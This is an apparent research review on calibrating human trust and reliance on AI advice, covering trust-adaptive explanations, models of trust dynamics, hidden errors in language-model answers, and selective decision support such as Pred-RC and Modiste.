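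The analysis covered only problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because people who agree with the AI almost always keep their answer. The higher the trust rating after one problem, the more often people switched to the AI's answer on the next, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 across the tasks. Higher trust also correlated with more over-reliance (0.50 to 0.78) and less under-reliance (−0.74 to −0.90).

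These correlations are so high partly because the researchers grouped decisions by trust rating and compared the groups' averages, which hides most of the variation between individual decisions.

Studies that compare individual people find a weaker link between trust and dependence. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a literature review, found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) also found notably low correlations among 149 people who classified patterns with an AI's help. How often participants agreed with the AI depended on how reliable the researchers had said it was.

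The link between trust and reliance looks modest with language models too. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in a conversational AI's competence predicted whether people followed it, but with a standardized coefficient of only 0.21, compared with 0.48 for their initial opinion. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches the claims in a language model's answer to evidence in research papers. The interface significantly lowered people's trust in the model but did not significantly change their reliance on it. Jones and colleagues found people following an assistant that they rated as unreliable.

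Trust adaptation could work despite this evidence. A low correlation across people means that a trusting person doesn't necessarily rely on a machine more than a sceptical person does. An adaptive system instead needs the same person to rely on it more when her own trust is higher than usual. Srinivasan and Thomason's correlations don't isolate this effect either, because they pool decisions from everyone, and the ratings of 9 and 10 may come mostly from people who always give high ratings. Their experiments on changing the AI's behaviour test it more directly.

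### Explanations and pauses

In the first of these experiments, the AI gave supporting explanations meant to raise low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason assigned participants to one of three conditions, with 30 people per condition in each version of the science task and 20 doctors per condition in the diagnosis task. One group saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. A second group also saw a supporting explanation on every problem. The third, adaptive group saw the explanation only when a participant's latest trust rating was below 5.

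GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the explanations in advance. Each was three or four sentences long and argued for whatever the simulated AI had recommended, even when the recommendation was wrong. The software made people wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer, to encourage them to read the explanation.

The second experiment had the same three kinds of condition but focused on high trust. When the latest rating was above 8, the adaptive group saw a counter-explanation, which kept the recommendation but gave one or two reasons to doubt it. For a question about why water is a good solvent for salts, the AI recommended "strong polarity", and the counter-explanation was that a low pH could help some salts dissolve.

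Both kinds of explanation helped at the levels of trust they were meant for. The ranges below cover the three task versions and compare the adaptive group with the group that saw no explanations:

| | Supporting explanations, trust below 5 | Counter-explanations, trust above 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Under-reliance** | 13–31% lower | – |
| **Over-reliance** | – | 10–23% lower |
| **Both errors combined** | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
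| **Accuracy** | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

All the improvements from counter-explanations and most of those from supporting explanations were statistically significant. The combined figure matters because an explanation that supports wrong and right advice alike could have replaced one type of error with the other.

Constant explanations helped less and sometimes did harm. Supporting explanations on every problem lowered the doctors' accuracy, and in the science task with the well-calibrated AI, they increased under-reliance among people with low trust. When the AI was overconfident, constant counter-explanations left people with high trust worse off than no explanations did. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw supporting explanations stopped believing them after seeing many misleading ones. They also suggest that people may examine counter-explanations less closely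 when every problem has one.

A third experiment combined the two methods, and this version had the highest accuracy and the fewest reliance errors in both tasks tested.

The researchers also tried slowing people down without telling them anything new. When trust was high, the software showed the recommendation and made the participant wait 10 seconds before deciding, which reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, it showed the message "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before the recommendation appeared, although it was doing no extra reasoning. This did not improve accuracy and did little to reduce reliance errors.

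A pause alone helped, and each explanation also came with a pause, so some of the benefit of counter-explanations may have come from the extra 15 seconds. The pause experiment also had no group that had to wait on every problem, so it can't show whether the pause needed to depend on trust.

### The test with a real language model

The last experiment replaced the simulated AI with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. Sixty people answered the science questions with its help, 30 with trust adaptation and 30 without. The model reasoned through each question ten times. The screen recommended the most common answer and showed its share of the ten as the confidence figure. If seven of the ten answers were "three", for example, the screen recommended "three" with 70% confidence.

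The same ten runs supplied the explanations. When trust was low, the adaptive version showed the reasoning from one of the runs that agreed with the recommendation. When trust was high, it showed reasoning from a run that reached the other answer, if there was one. The results again cover only problems on which the person and the model first disagreed:

| Trust rating | Measure | No adaptation | Trust-adaptive |
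|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 5 or above 8** | Accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| **Below 5 or above 8** | Under-reliance plus over-reliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| **Below 5** | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| **Above 8** | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The combined figure adds the share of right advice people rejected to the share of wrong advice they followed, so it could in principle reach 200%.

Accuracy rose by more than nine percentage points with the addition of a few sentences of text. Srinivasan and Thomason conclude that access to a trust signal is enough for a language model to improve joint decisions. However, they report no significance test for these figures, and no group saw explanations all the time. The experiment shows that people did better with some explanations than with none, but it can't show that timing the explanations according to trust caused the improvement.

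At high trust, the drop in over-reliance may have come from showing counter-explanations when the model's runs disagreed, rather than from adapting to trust. The software could show a counter-explanation only if at least one of the ten runs had reached the other answer. A fixed rule that showed one to everyone in those cases might have reduced over-reliance just as much.

### Timing and frequency

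The earlier experiments did include groups that always saw explanations, but they leave a similar gap because the adaptive groups saw explanations both at selected moments and less often. People may skim a message that appears 30 times in a row but read it more carefully when it appears only 8 times, whichever 8 those are. Separating the effect of timing from the effect of frequency would require another group that saw as many explanations as the adaptive group, but at random moments. None of the experiments had one.

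The results at low trust make this gap more serious. At those moments, the adaptive and constant groups both saw a supporting explanation, so a difference between them probably comes from what they had seen before. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that constant exposure to misleading explanations wore down people's belief in them. If frequency is the cause, a system that showed explanations rarely and at random might also avoid that problem.

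Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, ran an experiment with the kind of control that is missing here. Thirty-two people answered general-knowledge questions with five options while sensors recorded their skin conductance and mouse movements. When the software classified someone as struggling, it offered an explanation from a language model. Everyone worked under three conditions. In the first, the software adjusted its threshold for offering help according to the person's performance and reactions to earlier offers. In the second it made the opposite adjustments, and in the third it made random ones.

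| Adjustment | Accuracy | Offers of help | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matched to need** | 62% | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| **Random** | 55% | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| **Reversed** | 51% | 11.5 | 6.0 |

Accuracy was significantly higher with matched timing than with random timing (*p* = 0.008), and the number of offers did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the timing of a language model's offers of help can matter. But people also accepted significantly more help when the timing matched their need, so part of the gain may come from the amount of help they received. Liu and colleagues' software estimated mental strain, which differs from trust because a person can struggle with a question while trusting the AI completely. Their design would suit a trust-adaptive assistant well, but their result doesn't replace the missing test of one.

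### Comparing moments of extreme trust

Most of Srinivasan and Thomason's main results come from moments when trust was below 5 or above 8. The explanations could change a person's later trust, and so change which moments entered the comparison. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but it doesn't guarantee that the people with low trust halfway through are similar across groups.

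Suppose each group contains ten people with low trust. Five are careful and get 70% of disagreements right, and five are careless and get 50% right. Without explanations, all ten stay at low trust, and their average is 60%. Now suppose explanations improve nobody's decisions but raise the trust of the careless five above the threshold. Only the careful five remain at low trust, and their average is 70%. The explanations seem to have raised accuracy by ten points, although everyone decides as before. The bias could also run the other way if the careful people's trust rose instead.

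Srinivasan and Thomason address the related problem that people with persistently low trust contribute more low-trust moments than others. Their significance test allows for repeated decisions by the same person, and they also calculated an average for each person. With these averages, the trends were similar, but most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough data to measure over-reliance or under-reliance. Neither step accounts for the possibility that the explanations changed who was in the comparison.

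The results for all disagreements, whatever the level of trust, largely avoid this problem, because people gave their first answers before they saw the advice on that question. The adaptive groups also did better on this comparison in almost every case, but by a smaller margin. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, since the AI behaved identically in the two groups whenever trust was not extreme. A cleaner check would use only the first time each person's trust crossed the threshold, because until then the adaptive group and the group without explanations had received the same treatment.

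### From fixed options to conversation

Even if timing based on trust did cause the gains, the experiment with LLaMA used the language model only as a simple decision aid. Participants couldn't ask it questions or reply to it. They chose between two fixed options, learned the correct answer after each problem, and told the system how much they trusted it.

Asking people to rate their trust could itself have affected the results, because someone who has just given a rating may think harder about the next recommendation. Srinivasan and Thomason compared people who gave ratings with people who didn't. Accuracy was 61.9% with ratings and 60.2% without, and over-reliance was 34.8% with ratings and 37.2% without. Schrills and colleagues also found that questions about trust had no effect on how people used an AI's recommendations. The ratings therefore probably did not produce the results. But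 few people would rate an assistant after every reply, and when Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from past interactions instead, their estimates were only moderately accurate.

They acknowledge other limits, including the need for real-time feedback, although they suggest that users without it may still adjust their trust based on their confidence in their own decisions. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI that made independent errors, so it could contradict itself on nearly identical questions. The participants were paid online workers from Britain and the United States, and the researchers would have liked to test more people, tasks and kinds of intervention.

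The AI's accuracy is a further limit, because current assistants make far fewer mistakes on school science questions than the systems in these experiments did. Suppose an assistant is right in 95 of every 100 disagreements with people who trust it highly. If counter-explanations cut over-reliance by 14 percentage points, as in the LLaMA experiment, they would prevent an average of 0.7 mistakes in the five cases where the assistant is wrong. But they would also raise doubts about good advice in the other 95 cases, and an increase in under-reliance of less than one percentage point there would cancel the gain.

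## The view that language models break the assumptions behind the findings

Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments kept the fixed options and quick answers of the older work. Several researchers argue that trust calibration depends on such conditions and that open conversation removes them. Benk and Sokol make this argument about AI advice in general. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out that research on trust in automation developed around bounded tasks with outputs that are fairly easy to measure, whereas chatbots are open-ended and change as people use them. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) compare chatbots to skilled salespeople and conclude that traditional models of trust "may be insufficient" for chatbots.

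None of these authors examines the robot models in detail. Their objections, combined with the models' equations and stated limitations, yield six assumptions behind the models: every outcome is visibly a success or a failure, the user has few actions, a single number represents her trust, the system has an accurate estimate of its own reliability, its ability is stable, and it does not argue its case.

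### Success and failure are visible

Both the trust-POMDP and the Beta model update trust after each success or failure. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) tested the Beta model on data from 39 people who each worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error in predicting their trust was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. They acknowledge as a limitation that the model treats performance as "dichotomous and immediately available after a task".

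Guo and Yang give the example of a home robot that reminds an elderly woman of a medical check-up, although the doctor has moved the appointment. She discovers the mistake when she arrives. If a language-model assistant gets a date wrong when summarizing a long document, she may never notice.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch such mistakes in *Is That Clear?*. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock, along with replies that language models had written in advance. Two of the three replies broke a requirement listed beside the chat, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the deadline was one week. Participants could ask for changes, and they named the mistake in 38% of the faulty replies, or 30% if the assistant had first asked them clarifying questions. When the researchers later pointed out the mistakes,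 participants said they had noticed 50% of them, or 40% if the assistant had asked clarifying questions.

Factual errors were harder to catch than broken requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a statement that contradicted a source participants could open. The researchers therefore left factual errors out of the main study.

Someone who thinks the findings transfer could reply that people do react as expected to the errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used AI to make diagrams, with error rates of 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the AI less. This suggests that the effect of visible failures carries over to generative AI, but it doesn't address failures that users don't see.

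### What hidden errors do to trust

Guo and Yang's model allows a rough calculation of the effect of hidden errors, although they do not make this calculation themselves. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time, and its user notices one error in five. If she takes every other answer to be right, the assistant appears to be right in

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.94

of cases. In the Beta model, trust in a system with constant reliability *r* eventually settles at

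*rw*ₛ / (*rw*ₛ + (1 − *r*)*w*ᶠ),

where *w*ₛ is the weight of a success and *w*ᶠ the weight of a failure. If the weights are equal, this is simply *r*. The user can count only the failures she notices, so her trust settles at 0.94 instead of 0.70.

More experience does not correct the error. Suppose both parameters of the Beta distribution start at 5 and each answer adds 1 to one of them. Her trust starts at 0.50 and, on average, reaches 0.72 after 10 answers, which is close to the truth. It then rises to 0.90 after 100 answers and 0.94 after 1,000. The distribution also narrows, so she grows more certain of the wrong figure.

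The size of the error depends on how many mistakes she notices:

| Share of errors noticed | Where trust settles |
|---|---|
| **All** | 0.70 |
| **50%** | 0.85 |
| **38%** | 0.89 |
| **20%** | 0.94 |
| **5%** | 0.99 |

The 50% rate matches what Zheng and colleagues' participants reported noticing when the assistant asked no questions, and the 38% rate matches what they actually named. The lowest rate is close to the share of people who caught the factual error, which was one in 21.

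Giving failures more weight helps only partly. Guo and Yang found that failures did weigh more than successes for most people. If a failure counted two and a half times as much as a success, as in one of their illustrations, trust would settle at 0.86. It would fall to 0.70 only if each failure counted about 6.7 times as much. But someone who weighed failures that heavily would trust a system far too little if she noticed all its errors, and her trust would settle at 0.26.

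The calculation also depends on how she treats answers she hasn't checked. If she checked one in five at random, judged those correctly and ignored the rest, her trust would settle at the correct 0.70. Guo and Yang's model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that people see every outcome. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that people tend to accept unchecked answers. Participants kept the faulty paragraph in 92% of cases when they noticed nothing, 90% when they only suspected a problem, and 24% when they noticed the specific mistake.

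An adaptive assistant could miss the problem. If it applied the Beta model to a full record of its errors, it would estimate the user's trust at 0.70. Because that estimate would match its actual reliability, the assistant would give no warning.

### The user has few actions

Bhat, Shi and colleagues model a choice between two actions, and they count a recommendation as a success if it earned the person at least as much as the other action would have. This rule works because there is only one alternative. With ten actions, the recommended one could be better than eight and worse than one, and it isn't obvious whether that is a success. They acknowledge this and say that extending their account of how trust changes to more actions would be challenging. The other half of their model, which predicts whether a person will follow advice, extends easily.

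An assistant's user often has no fixed list of actions. Benk and Sokol argue that listing the options and deciding what matters is often the hard part of a decision, and that many studies avoid it by turning an open problem into a closed one. They consider the objection that trust calibration only needs a better mathematical treatment, based on statistical decision theory. They reply that such a treatment assumes the person's goals and the best possible choice are known, so it works only after someone has settled what the problem is.

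Having many actions also makes behaviour harder to interpret. A person who stops a robot arm probably doubts that it will succeed. Zheng and colleagues' participants asked for changes to 39% of the faultless replies when the assistant had asked no questions, and to 24% when it had. A request for a change could express a preference for a different option, so software that treated every such request as a sign of distrust would often be wrong.

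A designer could divide a long reply into parts and ask the user to accept or reject each one, as Zheng and colleagues did with paragraphs. Guo and Yang suggest grading performance on several levels, from extremely bad to extremely good. Both ideas reduce the problem when someone can grade the parts, but they help little with advice that is hard to grade, such as whether to change jobs.

### One number sums up trust

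Chen and colleagues represent trust in the whole robot as one number. *TIP* (2023), a model for teams of several people and several robots, also assumes that each person truthfully reports their trust as a single value.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it might be more accurate to represent trust with several dimensions that cover a system's different functions. The case for this is stronger for an assistant than for a robot that only clears tables. If an assistant answers 95% of translation questions and 55% of legal questions correctly, and a person asks equal numbers of each, a single figure for its overall accuracy would be 75%, which is 20 points too low for translation and 20 points too high for law.

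People may still behave as if they had a single level of trust. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, errors on one topic also lowered bets on another, though by less. Anthis and colleagues expected mistakes on easy diagrams to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, but found no significant difference. So a simple count of errors may lose less information than it seems to, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that both kinds of mistake have the same effect.

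A designer could also keep a separate estimate for each topic, but each estimate would then rest on fewer observations, and the boundaries between topics might not match where the assistant's ability changes.

Trust may also depend on whose interests people think a machine serves, which these models deliberately leave out. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them, so trust depends mainly on how capable it seems. That is reasonable for a robot arm that shares its user's goal of clearing the table. Gulati and Oliver argue that a chatbot's goals come from the organization that runs it, which may want to sell advertising or keep people talking. A user could then think an assistant is highly competent but doubt that it serves their interests.

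### The system's ability is known and stable

When Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that was likely to drop the wine glass, they gave the planner the probability of failure, 0.9, which let it calculate that the person should step in. Language models often lack such a figure. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) cites earlier research showing that language models tend to give plausible wrong answers with high apparent confidence instead of declining to answer.

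*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives some evidence on how many errors a model can find by itself. Researchers planted errors in answers and had Google's Gemini-3-Flash improve the answers. The model dealt with 81.7% of the errors unaided and 90.9% when a short user comment pointed to the problem without giving the solution. An assistant can't warn its user about an error it overlooks. These figures are only a rough guide to how often that happens, because finding an error someone else planted is a different task from recognizing one's own.

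The possible remedies depend on why the reliability is unknown. Benk and Sokol use "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities that someone could find out, and "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can obtain the missing information. A developer can test an assistant on tax questions with known answers, so its unknown accuracy there counts as ambiguity. No comparable test exists for advice about moving to another city. Even Okamura and Yamada's simpler comparison, whether the person or the system is better at the task, requires some standard for a good answer.

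Guo and Yang also assume that ability stays constant, which is why trust settles in their model. Modeled trust can therefore be slow to respond when ability changes. In the example above, average trust is 0.936 after 1,000 answers. If an update then doubled the errors the user notices from 6 to 12 in every 100, another 100 answers would lower her average trust only to 0.931.

Fabes and colleagues observe that providers can change a chatbot without telling its users, and that a chatbot with memory also changes in response to each person. A user may be dealing with a quite different system by the 500th exchange than in the tenth. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had already retired by the time their study appeared. Benk and Sokol add that an assistant may change its user's goals, and therefore the standard the user applies to its advice.

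A change in ability is less of a problem if the system can detect it, as Okamura and Yamada's software could when the storm began. Chen and colleagues say their planner could track changing ability with additional variables. A provider knows when it releases a new version, so it could test that version and tell users what has changed. Differences in reliability from one question to the next are harder to handle, because users get no notice of them.

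### The system does not argue its case

Chen and colleagues' robot arm couldn't speak, and their model does not include persuasion. Gulati and Oliver argue that trust in chatbots also comes from fluent language, human-like behaviour, quick and consistent replies, and ease of use. They describe this trust as often higher, quicker to form and less well calibrated than trust in industrial machines. They base their argument on earlier research and report no new measurements, and they call for studies of how far trust in chatbots departs from what the chatbots deserve.

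Zheng and colleagues' experiment shows that a small change in conversation can affect reliance. When the assistant asked two questions about the person's preferences before replying, people spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the reply, compared with 81 seconds when it asked nothing. They also accepted 52% of the faulty replies unchanged, rather than 39%. They felt better understood, but their general trust did not differ significantly.

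Part of this increase was reasonable, since the questions had let the assistant tailor its replies, and people also accepted more of the replies without mistakes. But the questions also seem to have made people less watchful. Participants accepted 60% of the replies with a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. All of these replies followed the preferences people had just given. A model that tracked only outcomes and overall trust would not capture this effect.

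A defender of the findings could add conversation to the trust model as another influence on trust and reliance. An assistant can also correct a user's trust by speaking, as with the counter-explanations in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments. The robot arm could lower trust only by failing on purpose.

### Evidence from a meta-analysis

If trust in chatbots works differently, the known influences on trust should predict it less well. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, combined data from 65 articles and compared chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms without a body. They found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the setting all significantly predicted trust. According to Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, the known influences predicted trust least strongly for chatbots.

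*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) compares this result with a 2011 meta-analysis in which the robot's own characteristics affected trust most, and the person's and the setting's had little influence. A model that updates trust only from performance may therefore leave out more of what affects trust when the machine is not a robot.

This modestly supports the view that the old assumptions fail. The meta-analysis first appeared online in 2021, so the chatbots it covered were older than ChatGPT. The weak prediction could also reflect poor measurement. In *Trust in AI chatbots*, Ng and Zhang (2025) reviewed 40 articles and found notable inconsistencies in how researchers define and measure trust in chatbots, which would make any real relationship harder to detect. A factor that explains little of the difference in trust between people may also still change one person's trust over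 time.

### Which assumptions experiments can test

Experiments could test most of the points in dispute. Researchers could plant errors in an assistant's answers over many sessions, record which ones people notice, and see whether trust rises towards the success rate people perceive. They could test whether separate trust estimates for different topics predict reliance better than a single estimate. On questions with known answers, they could compare the assistant's stated confidence with its accuracy. They could also replace the model partway through a study and measure how long people's trust takes to adjust.

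An experiment could test the effect of persuasion by comparing two assistants that give identical advice with identical results, when only one defends its advice if the user objects. The number of available actions is a feature of the task, but an experiment could still measure how much worse a model predicts behaviour when it reduces a free-form reply to "accept" or "reject".

However, an experiment on calibration could not test Benk and Sokol's claim that some decisions have no knowable right answer, because scoring the participants would require knowing the right answer.

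## The view that the method carries over but should not target overall trust

An assistant could estimate whether its user is about to rely wrongly on a particular answer, and step in only then. This would keep the robots' loop of estimating and acting without trying to correct the user's general opinion of the assistant. The case for this approach comes mostly from systems that predict what a person will do with one piece of advice, and from experiments on when people should overrule an AI.

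### Overall trust and reliance on one answer

A person's overall trust in an assistant can be accurate even when she is wrong to rely on a particular answer. In the earlier example, the assistant is right 95% of the time and the user, working alone, is right 70% of the time. Suppose software treats her well-founded trust as a warning sign and gets her to overrule a random 10 of every 100 answers. On average, 85.5 of the 90 answers she accepts are right and 7 of her own 10 are right, so accuracy falls from 95% to 92.5%.

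The result depends on how many of the assistant's five errors are among the ten answers she overrules:

| Errors among the ten | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| **0.5 (random choice)** | 92.5% |
| **1** | 93% |
| **3** | 95% |
| **5 (all of them)** | 97% |

She breaks even when three of the ten are wrong, an error rate six times the assistant's usual one. Overruling helps only where the assistant is less likely to be right than she is. The table also assumes that she is right 70% of the time on the questions the assistant gets wrong, but she may do worse if the questions that are hard for the assistant are also hard for her. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats overlap between what the person and the AI know as central to whether AI help improves decisions.

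If the assistant were right only 70% of the time, overruling it at random would not lower her accuracy on average. Srinivasan and Thomason's main experiments were close to this case. Their simulated AI was right 71% or 64% of the time, while laypeople alone were right 67% of the time and doctors 74%. They remark that high trust may be acceptable if the AI is far more accurate than its user, but these experiments did not cover that case. They suggest that future systems could also take the user's and the AI's confidence into account.

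### How Pred-RC chooses when to step in

Fukuchi and Yamada present Pred-RC (Predictive Reliance Calibrator) in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*. The system is meant for someone who works through a series of tasks and decides each time whether to do the task herself or give it to an AI. It can show her a cue, which in their experiment was the AI's confidence. It goes through four steps for each task.

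1. It estimates *p*, the probability that the AI will succeed.
2. It predicts the probability that she will give the task to the AI if she sees the cue (*r*₁) and if she doesn't (*r*₀).
3. It measures how far each prediction is from *p*.
4. It shows the cue if this would narrow the gap by more than a chosen threshold, that is, if |*r*₀ − *p*| − |*r*₁ − *p*| > threshold.

In one case, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The software predicted a 34.9% chance that the participant would choose the AI if no cue was shown, and a 65.7% chance if it was. Showing the cue would therefore narrow the gap between the AI's chance of success and the participant's chance of choosing it from 50.5 percentage points to 19.7. The software showed the cue, the participant chose the AI, and the AI was right.

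The predictions come from a neural network that uses the history of the collaboration, including the earlier tasks, the cues the person saw and the choices she made. It can therefore learn that a failure on one kind of task affects her reliance on similar tasks more than on different ones. It does not calculate an overall trust score.

Fukuchi and Yamada tested Pred-RC on CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to keep out automated programs. They trained the AI on two of four sets of images, so it read some styles well and others badly. They chose the images so that it was right half the time overall. To train the network, they collected choices from 151 people, who each worked through 60 images and saw cues at random moments. The network predicted up to 81.6% of such choices correctly.

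Another 52 people then worked with Pred-RC, and the researchers scored how well people's choices matched what the AI could do. As cues became rarer, the score fell with random cues but hardly changed with Pred-RC, and the difference between the two trends was significant (*p* = 0.007). This comparison separates the timing of cues from their number, which Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments could not do. However, the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two methods, because the people who saw random cues were the earlier training sample. They also excluded about 40% of recruits in each round for failing questions about the instructions.

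The network's predictions were sometimes badly wrong. One participant saw the AI fail three times in a row and then started reading the images without it. Two images later, the network still predicted a 96% chance that this participant would choose the AI, with or without a cue. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the network had linked the image's blue background with choosing the AI and gave too little weight to the recent failures.

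### Comparing the system with its user

Pred-RC is designed to match a person's chance of using the AI to the AI's chance of success, but it does not account for how well the person would do alone. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge this limitation, which could worsen results when the AI is very accurate. Suppose the AI has a 95% chance of success on a task, the user has a 70% chance, and she is certain to rely on the AI. A cue that lowered her chance of relying on it to 95% would close the five-point gap, so Pred-RC with a threshold of zero would show the cue. Her expected accuracy would then fall from 95% to 93.75%.

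Okamura and Yamada's drone software avoided this mistake by comparing the system's reliability with the user's. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) made the comparison separately for each case. Their participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts, such as age and occupation. The software inferred each participant's decision rules from 20 unaided predictions and let the participant correct the rules. For each new case, it applied those rules to ten similar cases with known answers to estimate the participant's chance of being right.

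Ma and colleagues tested three ways of using the comparison. The first showed participants both their own and the AI's chance of being right. When the participant had the better chance, the second asked for their answer before showing the AI's recommendation, and the third hid the recommendation. Among 289 people, accuracy with these versions was between 75.4% and 76.7%, compared with 72.0% for people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 72.1% for people working alone. Only people using the second version were significantly more accurate than those who saw the confidence display (*p* = 0.027). The other two versions narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.078).

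People using the new versions agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations less often, but their ratings of trust in the AI did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only its confidence. This is some of the best evidence for the middle position. The estimates of people's ability were still rough, with a correlation of 0.48 between estimated and actual accuracy in an earlier test of 30 people.

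Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, learn a personalised decision-support policy, which is a rule that chooses which help, if any, to show a particular person on a particular question. They do this without separate estimates of the person and the AI. Their tool, Modiste, starts with no information about the user and records how often she errs on similar questions with each kind of help. It usually picks the kind with the fewest expected errors, but occasionally tries others to learn more.

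In one experiment, 30 people classified animal pictures either alone, with an AI's prediction or with a summary of other people's labels. The researchers had degraded the pictures so that each kind of help was reliable for different animals. People made significantly fewer errors with the better of two versions of Modiste than with any single kind of help or with a policy learned from other users (*p* < 0.001). Most of the robot studies did not compare adapting to an individual with using a good rule for everyone, as this experiment did, but it had only five people in each condition.

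In the other experiment, 50 people answered exam questions in four subjects with help from an early OpenAI language model. Modiste did better than giving no help but no better than always showing the model's answers. Most participants did better with the model, so there was little to gain by hiding its answers. With a much more accurate assistant, there would be even less to gain by showing answers selectively.

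Srinivasan and Thomason criticise Modiste for assuming that a person's response to each kind of help stays the same, when experience with the help may change her trust and therefore her response. This is a good reason to use trust as one input when predicting reliance, even if the system doesn't try to correct that trust.

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model a similar hidden quantity, the user's engagement with the AI's advice. Engagement falls when advice is redundant and rises when it prevents a mistake. The assistant predicts how the user would decide with and without advice, and stays silent on familiar tasks so that the user will pay attention on unfamiliar ones. In one simulation, 91% of decisions were correct with this approach, compared with 85% when the assistant always gave advice. But the simulated advice was never wrong, so the result is not evidence about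 over-reliance, and Steyvers and Mayer have yet to test the model with people.

Selective advice has worked with people, however. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) ran a large experiment in which an algorithm gave advice only when it was likely to help. People made significantly better decisions this way than they did with fixed approaches to giving advice.

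Software can also predict reliance for other purposes. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) describes a coding assistant that saves time by withholding suggestions a programmer will probably reject. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (2024) describes software that picks the explanations most likely to make a user's decision match the AI's. Neither goal protects someone who is about to accept a wrong answer.

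### Picking out the likely errors

To protect the user, the system needs some sign of which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 5% that are wrong.

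A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much this matters to users. They asked 110 people which of four colours was most common in a moving field of dots, showed them an AI's answer and confidence, and let them revise their choice. Four versions of the AI were each correct 66% of the time. As AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99, people's final accuracy rose from 67% to 69%, 73% and 78%. People also reached 78% with an AI that was correct only 55% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.99. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn what the confidence figures meant.

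Li and Steyvers also derive the best accuracy that a person could reach by overruling the AI whenever its confidence implies a lower chance of being right than her own. If the AI's accuracy is *a* and hers is *m*, it is

*m*[*a*Φ(*k*) + (1 − *a*)Φ(*k* + *d*)] + *a*[1 − Φ(*k*)],

with *k* = (logit *m* − logit *a*)/*d* − *d*/2. Here *d* is the distance between the AI's typical confidence when right and when wrong, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and logit *x* is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). The first term covers the questions she answers herself, and the second covers the right answers she accepts. For the assistant that is right 95% of the time and the user who is right 70% of the time, the formula gives:

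| AUROC | Right answers she overrules | Wrong answers she overrules | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.70** | 0.1% | 1% | 95.0% |
| **0.80** | 0.9% | 12% | 95.2% |
| **0.85** | 1.5% | 24% | 95.4% |
| **0.95** | 1.9% | 60% | 96.6% |
| **0.99** | 1.1% | 84% | 97.6% |

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* puts typical AUROC values for realistic factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. In that range, even ideal use of the assistant's confidence would add less than half a percentage point to accuracy. If the assistant were right only 70% of the time, an AUROC of 0.80 could raise accuracy to 79%. Targeting likely errors is therefore safer than targeting high trust, but its benefit also shrinks as assistants improve. The calculation assumes that the user is equally likely to be right on every question, and a user who knows her own strengths could gain more.

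Newer models vary widely in how well their confidence predicts their success. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances on 100 open mathematical conjectures. The probabilities were inaccurate, but they tended to be higher for successes than for failures (AUROC 0.714). *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model's reported confidence in its factual answers averaged almost 99%, and it was no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from errors (AUROC 0.471).

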